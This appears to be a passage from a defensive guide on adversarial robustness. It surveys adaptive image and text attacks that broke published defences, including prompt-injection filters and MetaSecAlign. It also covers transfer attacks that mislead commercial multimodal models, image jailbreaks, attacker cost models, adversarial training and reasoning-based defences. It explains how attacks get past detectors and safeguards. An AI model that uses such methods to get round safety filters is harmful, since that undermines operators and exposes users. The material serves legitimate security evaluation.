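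Removing CrossMax during the search for altered images improved the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. The researchers computed the images on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' predictions instead, then tested them on the full defence. Most of the images still worked, so CrossMax had mainly made them harder to find rather than making the model robust.

Another check could have exposed the problem before anyone designed a new attack. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every photo is certain to have a misclassified version within the budget, then runs the original attack on the retrained model. A good attack should find these planted failures nearly every time, but the original attack found them only 60% of the time.

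The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had changed images by more than its limit allowed. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could add another 8/255 because the code measured the change from the previous round's image instead of the original. The largest change was about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the table shows their corrected results. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

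Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the budget and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary. A figure near 20% would be better than the 13.6% in the table but less than half of the original 48%, and someone else might find a better attack. Fort adds that some of the successful attacks also changed what people saw. At a lecture, most of the audience gave the same answer as the model, that an altered picture of a house showed a road. The audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of answers, so this doesn't show how common the effect is. But on photos only 32 pixels wide, a change of 8/255 may sometimes change the right answer.

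### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeated this kind of study on text in October 2025. They tested 12 defences for language models, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others, such as MELON, meant to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

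Two of the defences added wording to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Four other defences were filters that look for attacks in the text, and the most resistant, PIGuard, let 71% of adaptive attacks through.

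Even the automated attacks understated how vulnerable the defences were. The researchers held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The researchers still consider filters worth using because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

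All these results come from text, so an operator can't assume that an image filter would also fail 90% of the time. The success rates also can't be compared across defences, because the researchers used each original paper's own test where they could. With images, however, the attacker still moves after the defender, and searching for a successful attack is usually easier than with text.

### Adaptation and strength together

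In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (September 2026), Zhang, Mistry and colleagues varied the strength of an adaptive attack on multimodal models. The attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers so that the model will continue the pattern. Their defence uses a detector to score how harmful each input looks. The system answers low-scoring inputs as usual, refuses high-scoring ones, and adds examples of safe behaviour to those in between.

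Image attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL succeeded 57.7% of the time without the defence and 25.6% with it. The researchers then let the attacker also alter the input to lower the detector's score, without access to the detector's internals.

| Budget for fooling the detector | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.6% |
| 2 | 32.2% |
| 4 | 38.2% |
| 8 | 43.7% |
| 16 | 46.8% |
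| 16, hardened detector | 40.8% |

The budgets are presumably in colour steps out of 255. A budget of 0 probably means that none of the changes were aimed at the detector, rather than that the images were untouched. The success rate at that budget, 25.6%, is the same as that of the ordinary attack, which already altered images by up to 16/255.

The defence lowered the success rate by 32 points, but the adaptive attack at a budget of 16 recovered 21 of them, or about two thirds. With the hardened detector, it recovered a little under half. Testing with only the ordinary attack would have made the defence look about three times as effective as it was against the strongest attack in the table. The defence still helped somewhat at every budget, and the four other models in the experiment showed the same pattern. The hardened detector's result fairly measures its robustness only if the attacker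 adapted to that detector rather than the old one.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

A reader of a security report usually can't repeat the attacks but can look for results that make no sense. Athalye and colleagues list five:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step works better than many | A longer search should do at least as well |
| An attack without the weights works better than one with them | An attacker with the weights could have used the other attack too |
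| Random guessing finds failures that the gradient search missed | The gradient is probably misleading the search |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | It allows every smaller change and many more |
| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole picture |

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign. The attack with full access left its accuracy at 80%, but images computed on a different model lowered it to 67%, which was enough to prove that the 80% figure was too high.

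The last sign needs some care with multimodal models, because no picture is guaranteed to make a model answer a harmful question, even though replacing the picture will change any good classifier's answer. In the study of the harm detector, a strong enough attack on the detector should bring the success rate back to about 58%, the level without a defence, but not necessarily to 100%.

Unexplained gaps between the success rates of similar attacks are another warning sign. Tramèr and colleagues examined a paper in which two versions of PGD succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although such versions usually differ by a few points at most. They found that the code left out a standard step of PGD. A report should also raise doubts if all its attacks are older than the defence, or if its authors don't explain how they adapted the attacks to the defence.

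A defence can avoid all these signs and still be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that its own, longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the five signs as a conclusive test, because some masked gradients don't produce them. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) introduces six automatic checks for whether an attack failed because of its own faults, and reports trying them on more than 15 models. Such checks can show that a search went wrong, but they can't produce a better attack.

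### What a failed attack proves

A defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. Sceptics can point to the 13 defences broken in 2020, nearly all of which had survived adaptive attacks by their own developers. On this view, paying for adaptive testing gives an operator little more assurance than running a cheap static test.

Nasr and colleagues accept the premise. They write that a test can't prove a defence robust and can only fail to prove it broken, which is why testers should try as hard as they can to break it. But a failed attack can still be good evidence if it would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. Let r be the probability, before the test, that a defence is robust, and c the chance that the test exposes a defence that isn't. If robust defences always pass, the probability that a defence is robust after passing is

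$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-c)}$$

Given the record, suppose r is 10%. If a defence passes a static test that exposes one weak defence in five, the probability that it is sound rises to only 12%. If it passes an adaptive test that exposes nine in ten, the probability rises to 53%. The operator learns much more from the adaptive test, though the result is still far from certain. In either test, a successful attack that stays within its budget proves that the defence is weak.

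Nobody knows c exactly, but a tester can give reasons to think it is high. Planted failures are one way to measure how much an attack misses. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of the defence with separate detectors to zero, but they gave four reasons for trusting their results. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. Finally, images optimised to fool the detectors looked meaningful to people. This last reason has been less convincing since 2024, because the multi-scale ensemble had the same property and still failed.

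Some defences survive adaptive attacks. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues with the methods that broke most of the other defences. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, about the same as in the original PGD test.

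## What the attacker knows, can reach and can spend

Athalye and colleagues had the weights of the classifier they attacked. Someone who sends a doctored invoice to a bank usually can't look inside the bank's model, may never see its answers, and won't spend more on the attack than the invoice could bring in. These limits may be enough to protect some deployments with weak defences but not others, largely because an attacker can often compute the attack on a similar model that anyone can download.

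### Levels of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and weights, can see its internal states and can compute gradients. One with black-box access to scores can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text or label.

Scores show an attacker whether a change has brought them closer to the goal. Say a model is 97% sure that an invoice reads €100, and 95% sure after a slight change to the image. Its answer is the same both times, so an attacker who sees only answers can't tell that the change helped, but one who sees the scores knows to continue in that direction. An attacker can estimate the gradient without the weights by comparing the scores of many slightly different images.

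All three levels assume that the attacker can send inputs and see what comes back, which isn't always possible. What an outsider can get depends on how the company built the product and how it sells it:

| Deployment | What an outsider can usually get |
|---|---|
| Product that runs an unmodified open-weight model | White-box access, by downloading the same weights |
| Product that runs a fine-tuned open-weight model | White-box access to a close relative |
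| Private language model with a public vision encoder | White-box access to the encoder |
| Service that returns probabilities or confidence scores | Black-box access with scores |
| Commercial chatbot | Black-box access with outputs only |
| Somebody else's car, or a bank's internal invoice reader | Few or no queries |

A company that keeps its software secret may think of its product as a black box even when the product belongs in one of the first three rows. In the staged web shop, for example, the most successful attack needed only public versions of CLIP.

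A product fine-tuned from an open model may stay similar enough to the public original that attacks on one also work on the other. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 language model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 versions. They then attacked some versions by adding optimised embeddings in front of the request. Many of these attacks worked equally well on the other versions. The same kind of attack mostly failed to transfer between models that different developers had trained independently. These were text models tested without images, but multimodal models also receive images as embeddings, so the result is a warning to companies that build on open weights.

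Access can also improve over time, for instance if the attacker buys the same model of car and experiments on it.

### Why attacks transfer

An attacker without the target's weights can use a transfer attack, as in the driving study. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) contrasts such attacks with query-based ones, which use the target's replies. A transfer attack needs to send the target only the finished image, so limiting queries or watching for suspicious series of them does little to stop it.

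Transfer works because models that learn similar tasks from similar data tend to respond to inputs in similar ways. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

Here φ turns the input into an internal representation of H numbers, and w weights them to produce the output. The second network applies a reversible transformation Q to the representation, and its weights undo Q, so an altered image has the same effect on both networks.

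The result is different if the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal representation. This shifts the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), and the two shifts need not be alike. If Q is a random rotation, the change is as likely to push the second output in the wrong direction as in the right one. For the strongest attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

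$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 numbers in the representation, that is about 1.2%.

Real networks don't agree on every input, so attacks transfer imperfectly between them. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Images altered to fool some of these classifiers fooled the others about as often or slightly less often, but changes to the internal layers seldom transferred.

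### Results on commercial models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked several commercial models without knowing their designs or training data, which should make such models difficult targets. They computed the attack images on four public CLIP encoders. The attack starts with a photograph and an unrelated target picture, and alters the photograph until the encoders compute similar features for both. It succeeds if the commercial model then describes the target picture instead of the photograph. The attack ran for 300 steps per image. The first three columns of results come from 100 pairs of pictures and the last from 1,000.

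| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

In the study's main comparison, also with 100 pairs at 16/255, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. For GPT-6 Luna, two sets of results at this strength gave success rates of 58% and 76%, so small differences between the figures from 100 pairs mean little.

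The researchers counted an attack as a success if a judge model scored the answer's match to the target picture at 0.3 or more, which an imprecise description could reach. They also checked the answers for keywords that people had chosen for each target. In the main comparison, the answer contained all the keywords in 20% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An attacker who needs an exact result, such as a particular sum on an invoice, should therefore expect to succeed less often than the headline rates suggest.

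Newer models can be much harder to fool. The 2025 attack that Zhao and colleagues improved on succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, but only 40% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Different judge models scored the two tests, though that difference probably explains only a small part of the drop. Attackers improve too, and adding two more public models to the four encoders raised the new attack's success rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

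Reasoning about the image offered little protection. 98% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's older o3 model, which can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons. In one case it found and inspected a suspicious area, but its final answer was still close to the target picture.

People who were looking for alterations also missed many of them. Participants tried to identify the altered images in a set of 50, half of which were altered. They recognised 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and wrongly flagged 2% and 7% of the clean ones, respectively. A clerk who isn't expecting an attack would probably do worse.

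Zhao and colleagues also altered chest X-rays, and their attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 83% of the time on Claude 3.7, both now old models. They used the same target pictures as before, so the attack made the models describe an unrelated picture instead of the X-ray. Making a diseased lung look healthy is a different goal, and the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could achieve it.

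### Image jailbreaks transfer less well

Zhao and colleagues changed what the models saw, but making a model break its rules with an image computed on another model has proved much harder. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open multimodal models, searching for single images that would make a model give harmful and useful answers to many different requests. The search always succeeded against the model under attack, but the image had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image that worked on eight models at once still failed on models outside that group.

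The exceptions were near-copies of each other. In one test, four models started with identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image computed on the first raised the harmfulness of the others' answers, as scored by a judge model, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model itself. Further training weakened the effect. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes from 30% without an attack to only about 40%. An image computed on eight near-copies together worked almost perfectly on a ninth, unless the ninth had trained in two stages instead of one.

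Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they are not ruling out transferable image jailbreaks. They suggest that their search may have had too many images to choose from. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens has about 10¹⁰⁰ options, while the number of possible images of 512 by 512 pixels has almost two million digits. With that many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits only quirks specific to the attacked models.

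Gupta and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later proposed another explanation. They argue that an image affects a language model much as a direct change to its internal representation would, because each model's projection converts image features into embeddings in its own way. In support, they found that text jailbreaks transferred between models of the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, with success ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Attacks on the embeddings after the projection also transferred. An outsider can't normally insert embeddings there, so this finding is more useful for explaining the failures than for mounting an attack.

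Image jailbreaks have since had some success. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, computed an image on one open model and tested it on three small commercial ones:

| Model | Harmful answers without an attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
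| Average | 20% | 32% |

The image may account for only part of the 12-point rise, because the attack also added fixed wording to each request. On one set of requests to four open models, the average success rate was about 6% without an attack, 25% with the wording alone and 58% with both the wording and the image. The tests on commercial models also left out the most harmful requests, so they don't show how the models would respond to those.

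Misperception probably transfers better because it depends mainly on the vision encoder. Encoders trained on similar photographs all learn to distinguish dogs from bicycles, so an image that four public encoders encode as a bicycle probably contains features that a fifth will detect. The language model then describes what it receives, as normal. A jailbreak image's effect must also survive the projection and push the language model into behaviour that its developers trained it to avoid, and both the projection and that training differ between companies. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the perturbations in their successful attacks contained clearer shapes from the target picture, which fits this explanation.

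The explanation is an inference, because the studies attacked different models. But differences in perturbation strength can't account for the gap, since Schaeffer and colleagues let their search use any image. A bank worried about misread invoices can therefore expect little protection from keeping its weights secret. Secrecy gives a chatbot company more protection against image jailbreaks, though less if it fine-tuned an open model. Its users can still try jailbreaks in text.

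### What an attack costs

In traditional computer security, a system's work factor is the computational effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* applies the idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations each attack uses. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and computing a gradient adds about four more. A risk-compute curve is a robustness curve that plots the share of requests an attack has broken against the average computation used per request.

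The paper summarises each curve by the computation at which the attack first breaks half the requests, called the compute to 50% risk:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

Here λ is the number of steps the attacker may take per request, R̂ is the share of requests broken within λ steps, and C̄ is the average computation used per request. If the attack never breaks half the requests within the budget, the value is infinite.

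The table compares two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Computation is in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, 0.5B | Compute to 50% risk, 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | Success within ten steps, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
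| Known templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The larger model appears twenty times as hard to break by gradient search, mostly because it has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes about 15 times as much compute. An attacker who can choose would use the templates instead, which take less than three times as much compute on the larger model as on the smaller one. The most useful work factor for an operator is that of the successful attack that takes the least compute.

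Even the compute-intensive attack takes too little time to deter many people with something to gain. A gradient search on 200 requests, with up to ten steps each, took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request.

More computation doesn't always help the attacker. The success rate of attack text computed on the 0.5-billion-parameter model soon levelled off when the text was used against a different model with 8 billion parameters, reaching only 15% after ten steps. A plateau is better for a defender than a success rate that can still be raised with a lot of computation, although an attacker might get past it with another method.

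All these experiments used text, and none of the attacks adapted to a defence. A lighter version of Zhao and colleagues' image attack took 24 seconds per image on a single consumer graphics card. The version in their main tests examined five times as many sections of the image at each step, so it would take longer.

### Time, skill and opportunity

An attack requires more than computation. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rates attacks by attack potential, the overall effort and resources they require. Its general evaluation manual is the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and separate guides adapt the scale to particular products. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) lists six factors: the time an attack takes, the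 attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples of it, equipment, and the window of opportunity. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a similar list. Evaluators rate an attack on each factor and combine the ratings, so an attack that takes experts months with special equipment rates far higher than one an amateur can carry out in an afternoon.

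Both guides deal with hardware, and much research on attacks against AI pays little attention to such factors. In *FRAME*, which proposes a method for assessing the risks of these attacks, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) write that existing evaluations focus mainly on technical robustness and overlook where a system runs and how feasible an attack would be.

The scale's factors fit image attacks fairly well. Take the transfer attack by Zhao and colleagues:

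| Factor | What the attack needs |
|---|---|
| Time | Probably minutes per image, once the software works |
| Expertise | Enough to run published code |
| Knowledge of the target | None of its design or weights |
| Access to samples | None during the search, though test queries help |
| Equipment | A consumer graphics card |
| Opportunity | A way to get the altered image to the model |

Only the last requirement, being able to supply or alter the image, varies much between deployments. Anyone can upload a product picture to a web shop, but someone who wants to alter a scan inside a hospital first has to get into its network, so the same attack may be harder there. CLIP is already public and attackers have their own graphics cards, so an operator can't restrict either, but can often control who supplies the images.

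Developing an attack and repeating it also need separate ratings, because an expert may take a month to find a perturbation that works, after which an amateur can reuse the image in seconds.

### How much to assume the attacker can spend

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than current technology can deliver, not just a few days on a graphics card. They don't think a defence offers that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in 24 hours.

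*Risk Under Pressure* argues that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and that perfect robustness is unnecessary. Most physical security works this way. People buy good bicycle locks even though an angle grinder cuts through them within minutes, because most thieves look for a bicycle that is easier to steal.

The two papers agree on more than this suggests. *Risk Under Pressure* cites the finding that adaptive attacks broke 12 defences, and blames the earlier tests for ignoring what attacks really cost. The remaining disagreement is about a defence that can be broken at a moderate price. A simple calculation shows when the price is high enough. If finding a successful image costs S, each use costs c, and each use has a probability p of gaining G, then n uses are profitable when

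$$n\,(pG-c) > S$$

An attacker who spends €500 searching for an adversarial image, pays €1 per use and has a 50% chance of gaining €20 each time makes €9 per use on average, and starts to profit at the 56th use. The cost of the search would deter someone who can use the image only once, but not someone who can use it every day or sell it to others. Blocking repeated images may therefore protect the operator better than doubling the cost of the search would.

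Attacks also need less computing time as the years pass, so a system that has to stay secure for ten years can't rely on how long they take today. An attack from 2023 took 546 seconds per image on the graphics card that Zhao and colleagues used, and succeeded on GPT-6 Astra only 11% of the time. The lighter version of the new attack needs less than a twentieth of that time.

Apruzzese and colleagues raise a different objection in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), arguing that real attackers rarely use the methods that dominate research. If they are right, an operator who spends the whole testing budget on gradient attacks may miss the simple tricks that criminals use. The experiments on language models provide some support for this, since known templates were the cheapest attack on both sizes of Qwen2.5.

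This is a good reason to test simple attacks first, but a weaker reason to leave out gradient-based attacks. Testers use gradients to find failures quickly, even if a criminal would find the same failures by trial and error. Criminals also don't need to understand gradients if they can run code researchers have released.

The right assumption about the attacker depends on the potential harm and on what the operator can control. For a car or a robot that works near people, the operator should follow Nasr and colleagues and assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because one successful attack may kill someone and the machine may stay in use for years. The same applies to any product built on open weights that attackers have a strong reason to break, since they can use their own computers to search for attacks for as long as they like without the operator noticing.

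A web shop that refunds wrong purchases can reasonably follow *Risk Under Pressure* and aim to make attacks unprofitable, if it measures the cheapest attack and counts how often a seller could reuse a picture. Even if its model is private, the shop should assume that attackers have enough computing power for transfer attacks, but it can limit how many test queries each account sends. For a museum app that few people have reason to attack, it is probably enough to test simple tricks like those Apruzzese and colleagues have in mind.

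## What defences protect against, and up to what strength

After deciding which attacker to assume, an operator needs to find out whether any defence would stop that attacker. Published results are hard to compare because researchers have tested some defences at attack strengths of 1/255 and others at 64/255. Some tests also used a fixed set of old images, while others searched for images that would get past the defence. Most defences have a drawback even when nobody is attacking, often lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

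### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training attacks each image first, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\ q,\ y)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, so the developer tries to minimise worst-case risk directly. Nobody can solve that inner problem exactly for millions of images, so training relies on a short PGD search for each one. Malik and colleagues trained complete multimodal models this way, using three steps per image at a budget of 4/255.

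Which part of the model gets this training matters a great deal. The table compares versions of LLaVA that differ in their vision encoder and in whether the projection and language model were also trained on attacked images. Scores are averages over two image-captioning datasets and four visual question-answering datasets. The attacked columns show scores under the thorough search at 8/255.

| Version of LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
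|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, rest trained on attacked images | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6 | under 1 |
| Encoder hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

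Adversarial training on top of the ordinary CLIP encoder made the model worse at everything, nearly halving its caption score on unaltered photos, and gave no protection. Malik and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model can't learn robustness from fragile image features. A plausible reason for the decline is that CLIP's output for an attacked photo has so little to do with the photo that the language model learns to rely less on images.

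The encoders that performed best were adversarially trained from the start on a web-scale collection of images with captions. An encoder trained only on attacked images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, performed poorly even when it wasn't under attack. AdvXL-G, which had further adversarial training on ImageNet after the web-scale stage, was less robust than AdvXLCLIP-L, which skipped that second stage. Learning to match images with text seems to be what carries over to a model that generates text.

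FARE falls in between because its developers kept its features close to those of ordinary CLIP. A company can therefore put FARE into an existing product without retraining the language model, but Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness also limits how robust the encoder can become. In targeted attacks, FARE gave some protection at 4/255, but at 8/255 the attacker again usually got the chosen caption. The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted the attacks at both strengths.

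Once an encoder is robust, it is best not to train it further. Training the rest of the AdvXLCLIP-L model on attacked images helped a little with captions and more with questions. When this training also changed the encoder, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

These tests were demanding because the attacker had all the weights and computed gradients through the complete model. Adversarial training doesn't rely on hiding the gradient, so a strong standard attack with this access is already close to an adaptive one. Two attacks of a different type, also at 8/255, gave consistent results. The most robust version in the table kept only 47% of its caption score and 61% of its question score at 8/255. It is much harder to fool than an ordinary model, but a company using it to read invoices could not rely on it alone against attacks of that strength.

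How much ordinary accuracy a hardened model loses depends on the task. On unaltered photos, AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score is about 4% lower than CLIP's. On questions about text in photographs, CLIP scores 42.9, AdvXLCLIP-L 39.0, FARE 31.0 and AdvXL-G 22.6, so a buyer who looked only at caption scores could badly underestimate the loss in reading documents. Hardened models were also worse at judging whether an object was in the picture, with scores falling from 86.4 with CLIP to 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L, or 84.8 if the rest of the model had also trained on attacked images.

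Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, report that the best image classifier in the AdvXL project trained on about 5 billion examples. It correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photos and 71% of those attacked at 4/255. They object more fundamentally that the developer has to assume in advance which changes an attacker can make. A model trained against small pixel shifts has not been trained against stickers, and FARE even performs worse than CLIP on images with fog or low contrast.

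### More reasoning at run time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more. Doing so requires no knowledge of the attack and usually improves ordinary accuracy. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, to test whether more reasoning also makes models harder to attack.

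More reasoning generally made the models harder to attack with text. In one test the model looked up answers on web pages in which an attacker had planted instructions, and with enough reasoning the attacks almost never succeeded. People trying to make o1-preview break its rules needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and about 23 at the highest. Several of the attacks were adaptive, including a program that read the model's replies and revised its prompts. More reasoning didn't help when the rules themselves were vague, because the attacker could find a wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid.

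More reasoning helped only a little against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues gave a version of o1 with vision the Attack-Bard images, 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard chatbot. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. These rates count every wrong label as a success, so they include some ordinary mistakes. The test was also easy, because nobody had adapted the images to o1. An attacker who did so would probably have succeeded more often.

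McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning can only help if the model still gets usable information from the attacked image. They expected extra computation to add more robustness to models that had already had adversarial training. To test this, they showed three versions of LLaVA the Attack-Bard images and asked first for a direct answer, then for an answer after some reasoning. Each question offered 30 possible labels. Delta2, the most robust version, had adversarial training both in its encoder and later as a complete model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

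| Model | Unaltered, direct | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

Reasoning added 6.5 points on attacked images for ordinary LLaVA, 9.5 with FARE and 11 for Delta2. This order fits the hypothesis, but the differences between the gains are small for a sample of 200 images, and LLaVA's gain, though not clearly zero, missed a strict test of statistical significance. Results from two much larger ordinary models support the hypothesis better. In a harder version of the task with 1,000 labels, reasoning raised scores on attacked images from 27% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13% to 18% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Size alone evidently doesn't provide the robustness that reasoning depends on.

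In another experiment, InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, wrote thousands of tokens about each image. This helped significantly only after the researchers had hardened its vision encoder. For an attacked photo of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the ordinary model mentioned it 4 times, concluded it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

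Delta2's accuracy was about the same on attacked and unaltered images, but this doesn't show that it is immune at 16/255, because the images came from attacks on other models and may not have transferred. McDonald and colleagues also ran PGD directly on each model, with full access to the weights and the prompt. They asked for the shape, colour or texture of an object in a picture, such as a football, and the attacker tried to force a false answer like "cube". They gave the model a sentence describing the object correctly, in place of lengthy reasoning, and told it to trust that sentence over the image. Repeating the sentence gave the model more to process. The table shows the average number of search steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 combinations of image and question.

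| Model | Budget | Steps, no sentence | Steps, sentence given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | none succeeded in 100 | none succeeded in 100 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The FARE model here is lightly hardened, with a training budget of 2/255. Without the sentence, it lasted about 19 steps at 16/255 and about 7 at 64/255, barely longer than the unhardened model. The sentence appears to add 8 steps at 16/255, but each of the two averages has a standard error of about 7, so the gain could be chance. Delta2's gain at 64/255, eight times its training budget, is too large to be explained by chance.

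Even Delta2's 63 steps are not much of an obstacle to an attacker with the weights, since Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks for up to 10,000 steps. The result at 16/255 shows only that Delta2 withstood 100 steps. The sentence also told the model the right answer, which an operator wouldn't know in real use. The experiment therefore shows that a hardened model can still follow instructions under attack, but the method can't be deployed as a defence.

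The pattern was similar with a more realistic instruction. The researchers put an insulting sentence into a picture, told the models not to let text in the image influence them, and used PGD at 16/255 to try to make them repeat the insult. The instruction made Delta2 much less likely to repeat it and made little difference with FARE. Ordinary LLaVA did worse with the instruction than without it and eventually repeated the insult.

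Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made attacks on it succeed more often, though the prompt mostly failed against o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, at every setting but the lowest, perhaps because the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Operators can at least monitor reasoning length and treat extremes as suspicious.

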